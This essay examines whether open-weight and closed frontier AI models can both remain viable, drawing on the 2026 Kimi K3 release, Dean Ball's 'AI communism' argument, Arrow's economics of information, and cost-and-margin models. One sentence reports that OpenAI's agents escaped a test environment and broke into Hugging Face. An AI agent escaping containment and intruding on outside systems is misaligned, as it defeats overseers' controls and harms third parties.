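# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: whether both can last, or whether open release leads to AI as public infrastructure

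## Open and closed models, and the question between them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a paid connection, if at all. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, counts 96 models in 2026 and finds 51% of them open in some way, while the best-performing models from American companies are all closed.

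It is unclear whether open and closed models can both last. Training a leading model is expensive, and a developer that gives its model away, or competes with one that does, may have trouble earning the money back. Some conclude that open release will lead to governments paying for AI. Others expect both kinds of model to survive, and still others want public bodies to build AI as infrastructure whatever the market does.

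### Weights, training and inference

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers. Its network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each number, or weight, sets how strongly one unit acts on another. To train the model, the developer feeds it text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over billions or trillions of examples. Most of what the model has learned is stored in the weights, so a copy of them is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model.

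Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, which refines the model with further examples and rewards, takes less computing power but a great deal of human labour. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the developer spends before any customer pays for the system.

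Inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers, costs far less each time, but the cost recurs with every use. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) study llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. They explain that for every token (a word or piece of a word) the machine has to stream weights from memory to the processor, and on a home computer this traffic often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. The size of the file therefore largely determines who can run a model. Rounding each weight to four bits (quantisation) shrinks a model of 7 billion weights to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, as 1.56 terabytes, more than 400 times as much, even at only about four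 and a half bits per weight. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer cost even more to run.

One party pays the large cost of training a model, and whoever runs the model pays the recurring cost of inference. A company that downloads published weights pays only for inference. Most of the argument about open models and money starts from this difference in costs.

### Degrees of openness

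There are several steps between a secret model and a fully documented one. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) recommends treating openness as a gradient across data, code, weights and documentation, since a developer can share any of these and withhold the rest. The table adapts the scale that Bengio and colleagues use. Models in its first four rows are usually called "closed".

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
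|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app or website | Use the model through that interface | Midjourney v7 |
| A programming interface | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| A programming interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to a particular need | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
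| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | The same, for any purpose | Olmo (Allen Institute for AI) |

The step from the fourth row to the fifth is a big one for scientists. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An open-weight model comes with the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. They cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, on which performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those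 GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison. Open weights avoid this problem because a downloaded file does not change. But to work out why a model behaves as it does, a researcher may also need the training data or code.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though people often use it loosely. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, asks that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system. For AI, its *State of the Source at ATO 2025* says this requires code, data and a suitable licence as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe the definition requires, which is an account of what went into the training data and how the developer prepared it.

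Some releases are more complete. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, names Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron, and Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing weights, data and training code. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Initiative has approved. These licences cover what users may do with the model file, but they don't disclose how the developer made it.

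The fifth row of the table matters most for the question of who pays for AI. Missing training data frustrates scientists and auditors, but it hardly hinders a hosting company, which needs only the weights to start selling access to the model. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights after publication, and that users can remove a model's safeguards far more easily once they have them.

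### The release of Kimi K3

Open release is the older practice. OpenAI released GPT-1 with its weights in 2018, then held back GPT-2 in 2019 before releasing it nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta's Llama made open-weight language models popular in 2023. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. RedMonk notes that by 2026, with rare exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models came from China.

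On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, a record for an open model, and that it trails two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi K3 ranked behind the same two models and was comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which made it roughly third. It had lost that position by 1 September, when Mozilla found closed models in the first four places of the index and open models in the next four.

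At launch, K3 was available through Moonshot's own services, and the company promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

The weights came out on 27 July, as promised. Moonshot's statement, carried in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, lists the weights, a technical report and three pieces of software from the training system, but no training data. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, described the licence as a modified version of MIT, a standard permissive licence. That was true of the earlier Kimi K2, but Willison points out that the K3 licence no longer uses the MIT name and that Moonshot itself says "open weight". The new licence is also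 stricter. A business that sells access to models, and whose revenue (with its affiliates') exceeds $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Even so, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter when Willison wrote on release day.

The argument about where open-weight models lead had started before anyone could download the weights. Dean W. Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Less than a week after the launch, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser floated banning American companies from using Chinese models. Start-ups objected within two days. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then published a letter against restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI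 signed a day later, and Anthropic was not among the first signatories. By the end of the week, 235 companies had backed the letter.

RedMonk presents the companies' letter of 24 July as a reply to the proposed ban. *Openness as Antidote* (2026), from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, links it to another event that month, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face could not contain the intrusion with closed American models and turned to a Chinese open-weight one. On either account, the dispute was as much about security and rivalry with China as about who pays.

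### Two meanings of "public"

In economics, a public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use does not diminish it, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. The definition does not depend on who supplies the good, so a private firm can produce a public good, and many things that governments produce are not public goods.

The K3 file is non-rival, since a thousand laboratories can download it and the next one still gets the same 1.56 terabytes. That was also true before its release on 27 July, but Moonshot could then keep everyone else away from it. Now Moonshot cannot shut anyone out for long, because copies would survive on other machines even if Hugging Face deleted its own. The licence excludes some large hosting companies on paper, but RedMonk observes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all. The published file is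 therefore close to a pure public good.

By contrast, economists would class a data centre that runs K3 as an ordinary private good. It can serve only so many requests at once, each request uses capacity and electricity that another customer could have had, and the operator can turn away anyone who does not pay. In July, for example, Moonshot halted new subscriptions because it had too few chips, even though it had all the weights it needed.

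Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call weights on their own "inert" for this reason. They class frontier models as impure public goods because the models are useless without private complements such as computing power and energy. They compare the models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that a typical reader must hire a guide to find anything.

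The contrast is weaker for small models. Someone who runs a 3.5-gigabyte model on a laptop she already owns pays for little beyond electricity. Lee and colleagues argue that even she depends on others. They examined 7,681 accepted changes to the llama.cpp code between March 2023 and March 2026, and found that the share from individual contributors fell from roughly 65% to about 30% as the share from companies and the core team grew. Around 800 of the changes supported Nvidia's chips, nearly double the number for Apple's. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face. This is good evidence of who does the work but weaker evidence of who controls the program, because it remains free and a dissatisfied group can copy it and develop it independently.

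Public infrastructure is a shared foundation for many activities, and public bodies fund, run or regulate it so that access is general. Tan and colleagues give highways, libraries, water and electricity as examples. Unlike a public good, much of it is rival, since each extra driver on a busy road slows the others. Public AI correspondingly means models, computing power and services that are publicly funded, open to the public and accountable to it. Publishing weights creates the public good but doesn't determine who supplies the machines to run the model. Private hosts supplied the machines for K3 on the first day. The definitions don't require open release to lead to state provision, so if it does, the cause will have to be economic or political.

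### What coexistence would require

Coexistence here means that open-weight models keep appearing near the frontier while closed models stay ahead and pay for themselves. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, and anyone making a claim about it should specify whether they are counting unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, declined to make its Mythos model publicly available because of what attackers might do with it. Such a model can extend its developer's technical lead without being on general sale.

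Four conditions follow.

1. Closed models stay ahead. There is a lag, meaning a stretch of time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it, and the lag does not shrink to nothing.
2. The lead pays for itself. What closed developers earn from being ahead covers the cost of staying ahead with the next model.
3. Someone keeps funding open models, at a scale that holds them near the frontier, and keeps publishing the weights.
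4. Governments allow both. They neither forbid the release or use of strong open weights nor make it impossible to run a closed developer as a business.

The first condition depends partly on research and partly on imitation. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can shorten a follower's lag for a fraction of what the leader spent.

The amount a closed developer must earn each month to recover its training costs depends on how soon an open equivalent appears. Suppose a closed model costs $300 million to train and an open equivalent appears six months later. If every customer left that day, the developer would need to have earned $50 million a month above its running costs to recover the training cost, or $100 million a month if the lag were three months. In practice, customers do not all leave at once, and many also buy complementary assets, meaning what they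 need besides the weights, such as computing capacity, tools, support and contracts. Where those assets matter little, the likely result is commoditisation, in which products become so alike that sellers can compete only on cost.

Meeting one condition can also undermine another. If a backer of open models succeeds so well that closed models lose their lead, the second condition fails. The consequences also depend on which condition fails. If funding for open models runs out, or governments ban them, only a closed market remains, which is far from AI as public infrastructure. Only a failure of the first or second condition puts the financing of frontier training in doubt. Even then, the state is one of several possible funders, since chipmakers and companies with large profits elsewhere already fund models for their own reasons. The arguments of the three camps come next, starting with Ball's,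 followed by the evidence on the four conditions in the order listed.

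## The argument that open release ends in state-provided AI

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball posted six observations about the model on X. Ball had advised on AI policy in the White House before he joined OpenAI. He thought K3 was very good and doubted that distillation could account for its performance. The third and fourth observations, on open-weight models in general, started the dispute. onusoz (2026), who disagreed with them, reposted the full text two days later.

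In the third, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they "deter further AI capex", or capital expenditure, which in AI goes largely on chips and data centres. He found it odd that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so fond of open models. In the fourth, he described "one probable outcome" of a world in which open-weight models dominate. AI would stop being a market product and become a "public good", which the state would ultimately provide as "digital public infrastructure". He called this "full AI communism" and added that China proposes exactly that.

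Ball's phrase "one probable outcome" allows for others, but he also made the much stronger claim that he had never met an advocate of open weights who did not "ultimately concede this is where things end".

### From free weights to public money

The post is short and skips most of the reasoning. Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. Once weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to the model. These companies have no training bill to repay, so competition pushes the price of that level of capability towards the cost of inference.
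2. A closed developer whose model is no better has to cut its own price, and its margin shrinks.
3. Investors paid for frontier training because they expected those margins. Expecting less, they fund less of it.
4. People still want better models, but no private company can recover the cost of making them. Only the state can pay without needing the money back, so in the end the state supplies AI.

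Ball had described the pressure on margins a few weeks earlier in his June essay, *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, which Willison quotes. Ball wrote that developers recoup "a significant fraction" of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. He was complaining then about release delays, which shorten that period.

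He explained the third step when critics pressed him in July. According to cloudmagazin (2026), he said that open models spread capable AI about as quickly as closed ones do but slow progress at the frontier, because a developer has little reason to spend billions on a training run if a free equivalent soon follows.

To support the last step, he described an experience from his time in government. Accelerationists had lobbied him to support a federally funded data centre so that start-ups could train models with a subsidy and give them away. They told him that AI could not progress any other way. The data centre would have an "eleven or twelve-figure" budget, meaning at least $10 billion and possibly $100 billion or more.

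The story is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ball does not name the lobbyists and a start-up would welcome a subsidised data centre whether or not it needed one. Private companies can also afford the sum. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 alone at $125–145 billion. The story suggests that some supporters of open models believe private money will not fund them. But they were asking the government to pay for computing power, and private start-ups would still have built the models.

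Ball's employer, OpenAI, has an obvious stake because it sells access to closed models and loses money when their margins fall. *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on the release, reproduces much of what followed. Ball complained that large accounts with no background in AI now commented on everything he did because he worked at OpenAI, and he conceded that his own account had become "a form of commercial speech". Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, replied that the company does not tell its staff what to write. Mowshowitz expects some bias from anyone who works at a major lab, but says Ball made similar comments before he joined OpenAI. The company itself signed the July letter against restrictions on open models. Its interest is a good reason to check each step of the argument, but does not make any step false.

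In later posts, Ball said he stood by his 2024 writing, when he wanted America to lead in open-source AI, and by his government work supporting open weights. He now thought frontier models were nearing the point where publishing their weights would be too dangerous for national security. In the follow-up passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball discusses that danger and does not return to the economics.

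### Arrow on goods that anyone can copy

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) treated invention as the production of information and concluded that competitive markets would probably produce too little of it. Most of his reasons also apply to model weights.

Information can be expensive to produce, but passing it on usually costs almost nothing. Once the information exists, that near-zero cost is the efficient price, because a higher price turns away people who could have used it at nobody's expense. But at a price of zero, nobody has a commercial reason to fund the research. The owner also struggles to charge more than zero, because any buyer can reproduce the information and end the owner's monopoly.

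The owner can keep the information and use it privately, which is roughly what a closed AI company does when it keeps the weights and sells only the answers. Arrow saw two drawbacks. Other people might make better use of the information than its owner does. The information is also hard to keep secret, because employees change jobs and because any productive use of it reveals part of it, as happens in distillation.

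Risk adds to the problem, because nobody can know in advance what research will yield, and insurance against failure would weaken the researcher's incentive to succeed. The best remedy Arrow found within private enterprise was a large corporation that in effect insures itself by running many projects, each small compared with its revenue. A start-up that stakes most of its funds on one training run can't insure itself this way.

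Arrow also remarked that in "an ideal socialist economy" the reward for invention would have nothing to do with what users pay. That is close to the state-provided AI that Ball's argument ends in, but Arrow meant it as a standard of efficiency, not a prediction that private research would disappear. A free-enterprise economy rewards invention through patents and secrecy, which keep the results from being used as widely as they should be. Arrow also described a halfway arrangement, the cost-plus contract, which is common in military procurement. A firm does the work, and the government bears the risk by covering the firm's costs and adding a fee. Arrow warned that such contracts are notorious for wasting resources.

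### When a closed model pays for itself

The example in the previous section, of a $300 million model that loses every customer on the day an open equivalent appears, can be made more realistic by letting some customers stay. Let F be the cost of training a model and T the number of months for which the developer sells it. L is the lag, the number of months before an open-weight model matches it. The developer earns a margin (revenue less running costs) of m a month until then and r a month afterwards. It recovers the training cost if

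mL + r(T − L) ≥ F

The table uses invented figures in billions of dollars. Training costs 6, the early margin is 2 a month, and the model sells for 12 months.

| Lag in months (L) | Later monthly margin (r) | Total earned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Recovers the cost, with 2 to spare |
| 2 | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Falls short by 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 | Recovers the cost, with 1 to spare |

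Ball is worried about the second case. Customers value the model enough to pay $2 billion a month above its running costs, but the developer still loses money because the free equivalent arrives too soon. In the third case, the equivalent arrives just as soon, but the developer keeps 15% of its early margin, and ten months at that level is enough to prevent a loss.

Rearranging the formula shows that the shortest lag the developer can survive is (F − rT) / (m − r). If it earns nothing after an open model matches it, it needs a lag of three months. With a later margin of 0.3, it needs about six weeks. At 0.5 it needs no lag, because it would earn the full 6 over the year even if an open model matched it on release day. The developer therefore fails only if the lag is short and the later margin is close to zero. Mozilla puts the measured lag at about 4.4 months, which is longer than the developer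 needs in any of these cases, but the costs and margins used here are invented, and real ones could easily reverse the result.

The cost of training is also rising. Bengio and colleagues report that development costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that on this trend the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Matsuoka, who works at RIKEN, a Japanese state research institute, estimates that a frontier run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. He projects that this will roughly double every year, reaching $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. If F in the example doubled to 12 while margins stayed the same, even a four-month lag would leave the developer $4 billion short. A developer whose lead is long enough to recover the cost of this year's model will recover the cost of next year's only if its revenue grows about as fast as training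 costs.

A developer also has to spend the money before it knows how long its lead will last. Suppose that lags of two and four months are equally likely, and that the later margin is zero. On average the developer earns $6 billion and breaks even, but it has a 50% chance of losing $2 billion. Few investors would take that risk with no expected profit, so the threat of fast imitation alone can discourage training.

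The model leaves out closed competitors, which can also end the profitable months. In the June essay, Ball blamed lower margins on competition in general. If a closed competitor catches up after two months and starts a price war, an open model released in the fourth month reduces margins little further. Some of the decline in margins that critics attribute to open weights would therefore happen without them.

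### Do prices and margins really collapse?

The cost of inference sets a floor on prices, and that floor is high for a very large model. Mowshowitz notes that K3 launched only modestly cheaper than the leading closed models. K3's licence terms also give Moonshot a way to charge large hosts. A smaller model under a permissive licence threatens a closed developer's prices more, because any host may sell access to it and needs less hardware to do so.

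Few people dispute that prices fall for models below the frontier. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply to Ball on the blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) agrees that parts of the model market are becoming commoditized. But he cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson's point that tokens from different models are not interchangeable. Customers care about the cost of finishing a task, so Stout argues that an American company whose model a rival has distilled can still compete if its own version is more efficient or suits the job better.

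The blog post *Open-source communism*, another reply to Ball, takes this argument further. It predicts that as the gap between models narrows, customers will care less about raw intelligence and more about integrations and developer tools. Similarly, it argues, PC users switch to Apple for everything that surrounds the machine and would not switch for a faster processor alone.

In the model's terms, both replies amount to the claim that r stays well above zero. Matsuoka thinks this depends on how premium models are priced. Under what he calls sticky pricing, premium models hold their price because of contracts, compliance requirements and the trouble of switching. Under coupled pricing, customers use software that routes each request to the cheapest adequate model, and premium prices fall along with the rest. He thinks closed models could survive as luxury cars do, with a minority of customers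 who really need them paying for their development. The alternative he sees is for closed developers to enter the mass market and accept commodity margins.

Defenders of open models disagree about whether customers will stay with one provider. In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, Bedor says that users of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex will switch over a small difference in price or reliability. Bedor rejects Ball's conclusion, but this claim strengthens the second step of Ball's argument.

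Stout also argues that Ball contradicts himself by saying both that frontier capability is valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. In his view, free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for frontier capability, and if customers leave, it is because they don't think that capability is worth the premium.

But he can, and the second case in the table is an example. The customers there leave for a copy that might not have existed, or might have come much later, if nobody had paid for the original. Their leaving shows that they prefer a cheap copy to an expensive original once both are available, not that the original wasn't worth making. The difficulty Arrow identified is that information can be worth far more than it costs to produce and still earn its producer too little.

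Stout thinks a trade complaint would be more plausible. Ball had attributed China's releases partly to a habit of aggressive exports, and under trade law, a state-backed rival that sells below cost to damage a foreign industry is dumping. Stout doubts that the complaint would succeed, because predatory pricing usually makes sense only if the seller can raise prices later, and a laboratory that has given its weights away can hardly do that. This is a fair objection to the legal theory, but it is less reassuring about a closed developer's finances, since a free model takes away the same customers whether or not its maker ever profits.

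### Lambert's case for a slower frontier

In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who worked on the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, agrees with Ball about investment. He argues that strong open models leave the closed labs with less profit to put into the next model. They also lower what investors think those labs will eventually be worth, which makes the next round of fundraising harder. Lambert expects the two effects together to delay the most transformative AI.

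He welcomes this because more businesses can use cheaper models to build their own specialised tools, power is less concentrated in the leading labs, and society gets more time to deal with each new capability. He does not expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies, and he thinks the remark about communism "missed the mark". He therefore accepts the third step of the argument but no later ones, which is consistent because frontier investment can fall a long way before private companies abandon it.

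The direction of the effect is also in some doubt. Mowshowitz observes that open release lets everyone build on everyone else's work, and believes this mattered historically. Lambert gives an example, though he uses it to make a point about Chinese efficiency. Moonshot's K3 has an attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, similar to designs that academics did much to advance and that researchers introduced openly in late 2024. By mid-2026 such designs were in frontier models. Moonshot credits the mechanism and other changes with making K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's.

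Published methods of this kind reduce F for closed developers too, while open weights reduce L and r. Mowshowitz guesses that if frontier developers had to publish everything, the lost income would probably outweigh the benefit of shared knowledge. That seems plausible for a rule that covered every frontier model. When only the followers publish, the leaders can read their papers and keep their own secrets, so it is harder to tell which effect is larger.

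### Who pays when customers do not

Even if a closed developer cannot recover its costs, the state need not step in. Stout replies to Ball that "A commodity is not communism." He points out that private parties supply public goods too, and open-source software is the standard example. Linux, the free operating system, duplicated much of what Windows and macOS do and became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Companies funded it because it helped them sell other products and services.

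Linux settles the point of definition, but it is a less reassuring precedent for frontier training. Programmers can improve an operating system a little at a time, and each company can contribute the part it needs. A frontier training run is a single large expense that someone must pay before anyone has a model to use. Mowshowitz considers the similar case of Android, which Google pays for and gives away, and presumes that this arrangement would not be financially viable at current levels of AI spending.

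Spending less on training may be part of the answer. The left-hand side of the formula is also the largest training budget a developer can recover. With a two-month lag and no later margin, a $6 billion run loses money, but a $4 billion run breaks even if its model sells as well as the $6 billion one would. It would probably sell somewhat worse, so the sustainable budget would be below $4 billion but still substantial. Investors who turned down the larger run could fund the smaller one, and frontier models would improve more slowly.

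Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, suspects that a good-enough model can be much smaller than today's frontier models, and suggests working on shrinking models instead of scaling them up. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth after two years. If cost fell at the same rate, a capability that costs $6 billion to train today would then cost $750 million, which a developer could recover in a year from a margin of less than $65 million a month.

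Companies can also pay for training with profits from their other businesses. In the second case, the gap is $2 billion, less than 2% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. A company of that size is close to Arrow's self-insuring corporation, and it may gain from a model that earns nothing directly. Bedor suggests that Google and Meta might give models away to keep rivals out of advertising, and that Nvidia sells chips whether its customers run open or closed models. But these are better reasons to fund a strong open model than to fund the most expensive model in the world. The gap could also be ten times as large at Matsuoka's prices for 2030.

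A developer could also stop selling its best model and use it only in its own research and products. This would be a pure case of Arrow's private use of information. Rivals could not distil the model because they would never see its answers, but the developer would give up the income from selling it and would have to make money from its own use of the model instead.

The state can pay for AI without running anything itself, by buying access for its own agencies, signing cost-plus contracts with private developers, or building the data centre that Ball's visitors wanted. Some public money may already be in the market. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks it is probably impossible to work out fully how far Chinese labs depend on state subsidies. If they depend on them heavily, a government is helping to finance the models that put pressure on closed developers'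 margins, while private investors continue to fund frontier development.

Governments also own computers that could run open models for the public. Matsuoka distinguishes national-laboratory machines, such as Japan's Fugaku, from commercial data centres because governments buy such laboratory machines to serve a mission and do not expect to recover the cost by selling tokens. These machines can offer open-weight inference for less than a private host must charge. If governments did this on a large scale, they would reduce the margins of closed developers and private hosts, and might cause the shortage of private funding that Ball expects from open weights.

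## The argument that open and closed models can both last

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the alarm over Kimi K3 was overblown. His article *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published days after the announcement, is mostly about costs. A company that downloads K3 avoids the research costs but still has to pay for inference, and that expense grows with every sale. If generating the tokens that bring in a dollar costs 50 cents, revenue of $100 million comes with $50 million of running costs. Software companies are not used to this, because an extra copy of a program costs them almost nothing.

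Two companies that sell equally good answers will therefore compete on what each answer costs to produce, and Thompson expects closed developers to do well in that competition.

### The cost of a finished task

The cost of an answer depends on how much memory the model needs, how much computation each token takes, how efficiently the operator combines many users' requests, and how many tokens the model uses to get the answer right. K3's list price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 reportedly needs many more tokens for the same job, and Thompson concludes that its price advantage is moot.

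K3 is 40–50% cheaper than Sol per token, but only 29% cheaper for the same set of tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with Sol. K3 was also less than half as fast as Sol. GLM-5.2, a weaker open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost only $712 to run on the index.

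To show who makes money when products are interchangeable, Thompson imagines three suppliers that can each make ten units of the same good. At a price of $20, buyers want 25 units.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold at $20 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 |

Everyone charges $20, because at any lower price C would stop producing and some buyers would go without. In practice, A and B would charge slightly less to make sure they sell out first. C covers its running costs but has nothing left for research or debt, so it eventually goes bankrupt. Prices then rise until another supplier enters or the others expand.

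Thompson thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are in A's position. They sell each new level of capability for months before their competitors do, and they use their best models to find cheaper ways to provide it. By the time a task is routine, they have had longer than anyone else to reduce its cost. He doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run. He thinks they only look cheaper because computing power is scarce, which lets the American developers charge far more than their costs.

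The shortage also means nobody has yet seen this market work as Thompson describes. Lambert (2026) observed in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, in October that companies hosting open models were earning solid margins too. He added in November that models sold at such margins are "far from a commodity".

Suppose chips become plentiful and A can serve all 25 units itself. It charges just under B's cost of $15 and earns nearly $125, which is more than it earned when chips were scarce, despite the lower price. If a better open model then cuts B's cost to $11, A has to charge just under $11 and earns less than $25. A is still the cheapest supplier and has every customer, but it may no longer be able to afford its research, which the example leaves out. A closed developer needs a cost advantage large enough to pay for training, and Thompson gives no figures showing that it has one.

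Some evidence on prices has since come from the software company Village, which tracks the strongest model available at each budget, using estimated cost per task. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reports that an open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of budgets at the end of June and at just 3% by the end of October. The budgets ranged from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task. Closed models had taken over most of the cheap end as well as the expensive one, as Thompson predicted, and they did so while chips were still scarce.

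But these are prices, and a developer can offer the best price because its costs are low or because it accepts a thinner margin. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. If so, closed developers may have reached 97% partly by giving up some of the income they need. The share also moved 38 points in four months, so a few strong open releases could move it back.

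Thompson's second reason for optimism is volume. Training used to take more chips than inference, so developers charged high prices for inference to fund the next training run. He expects training costs to keep soaring, but he expects the inference market to grow much faster from now on because agents use so many tokens. This is a demanding forecast, because development costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year and profits from inference would have to grow about as fast just to keep up.

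If Thompson is right about costs, closed developers are safe, but it is less obvious why anyone would still use an open model. Taboga explains that better by describing what customers are buying.

### What publishing the weights leaves out

Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy who writes in a personal capacity, argues that open-weight models move profits around the AI industry without eliminating them. Customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. A coding agent such as Claude Code also needs software that prompts the model repeatedly, manages its context and recovers from failures. It needs tools, such as a browser or a place to run code, and a search system to find information newer than the training data. The provider also needs enough chips to answer promptly, which Moonshot lacked in July.

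Customers are reluctant to switch models once they have conversation histories, access permissions, connections to other programs and tests written around one model's habits. Taboga cites a study of usage in mid-2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost around six times as much as open ones that performed about 90% as well. This reluctance delays a move, but a large enough saving overcomes it. Taboga also reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

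Guarantees matter most to banks, hospitals, law firms and governments, which need documentation of how their data is handled and a supplier they can hold liable. Downloading a model does not give them a supplier bound by contract. A service run from China has a further problem, because Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence.

Usage data may be the hardest asset to copy. Every provider collects its customers' corrections and signs of satisfaction while running its service, and can use them to improve its next model. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on how much of it rivals can recover through distillation, a question Taboga considers unsettled.

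These assets don't all protect the company that trains the model. Amazon or Microsoft can host an open-weight model on its own chips and promise to keep a hospital's data in the country. A small software firm can build a good coding tool around the same weights. Both would earn the profits Taboga describes without paying for any frontier training. Usage data is different because it is most valuable to a company that will train another model. So his argument is strong evidence that someone will make money from AI, but weaker evidence that closed frontier developers will make enough.

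### The precedent of open-source software

When open-source software spread in the 1990s, established vendors feared that a free substitute would destroy their profits. Three decades later, open-source and proprietary software are both profitable, and Taboga gives four reasons.

1. They often had different users. Open source suited organisations that wanted to inspect or change the code, run it on their own hardware or avoid depending on one supplier, and that employed engineers who could do so. Most other buyers wanted a finished system and someone to call when it failed.
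2. Proprietary vendors stopped competing on the price of a licence and sold what surrounded the software, such as managed databases, security and consulting.
3. Demand grew enough for everyone. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, whose businesses then bought proprietary databases and cloud computing.
4. Vendors turned open source into a business of their own. Microsoft went from hostility to supporting Linux on its cloud platform, and Oracle acquired the developer of MySQL, a free rival to its main product.

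Open models could survive even if Thompson is right that closed ones finish most tasks more cheaply, because users have different needs. A company that must keep its data on its own premises, or wants to fine-tune a model on that data, can't do either with a model that exists only on someone else's servers. Taboga thinks such customers are important but a minority, since they need chips, machine-learning staff and ways to test and monitor the model.

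Demand already appears to be growing. Taboga estimates that the closed models of four leading American developers handled nearly forty times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January 2025, though their share of traffic fell from 64% to 23%. He also sees OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma models as the equivalent of Microsoft's support for Linux. A company that controls a bottleneck, such as distribution or the customer relationship, gains when complementary products become cheap.

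Taboga identifies two limits to the comparison. First, companies rather than a volunteer community produce open-weight models, in expensive training runs, and publish them for strategic reasons, so a change of strategy can end the supply. Second, the vendors whose main product became a commodity lost money, even though the industry as a whole prospered.

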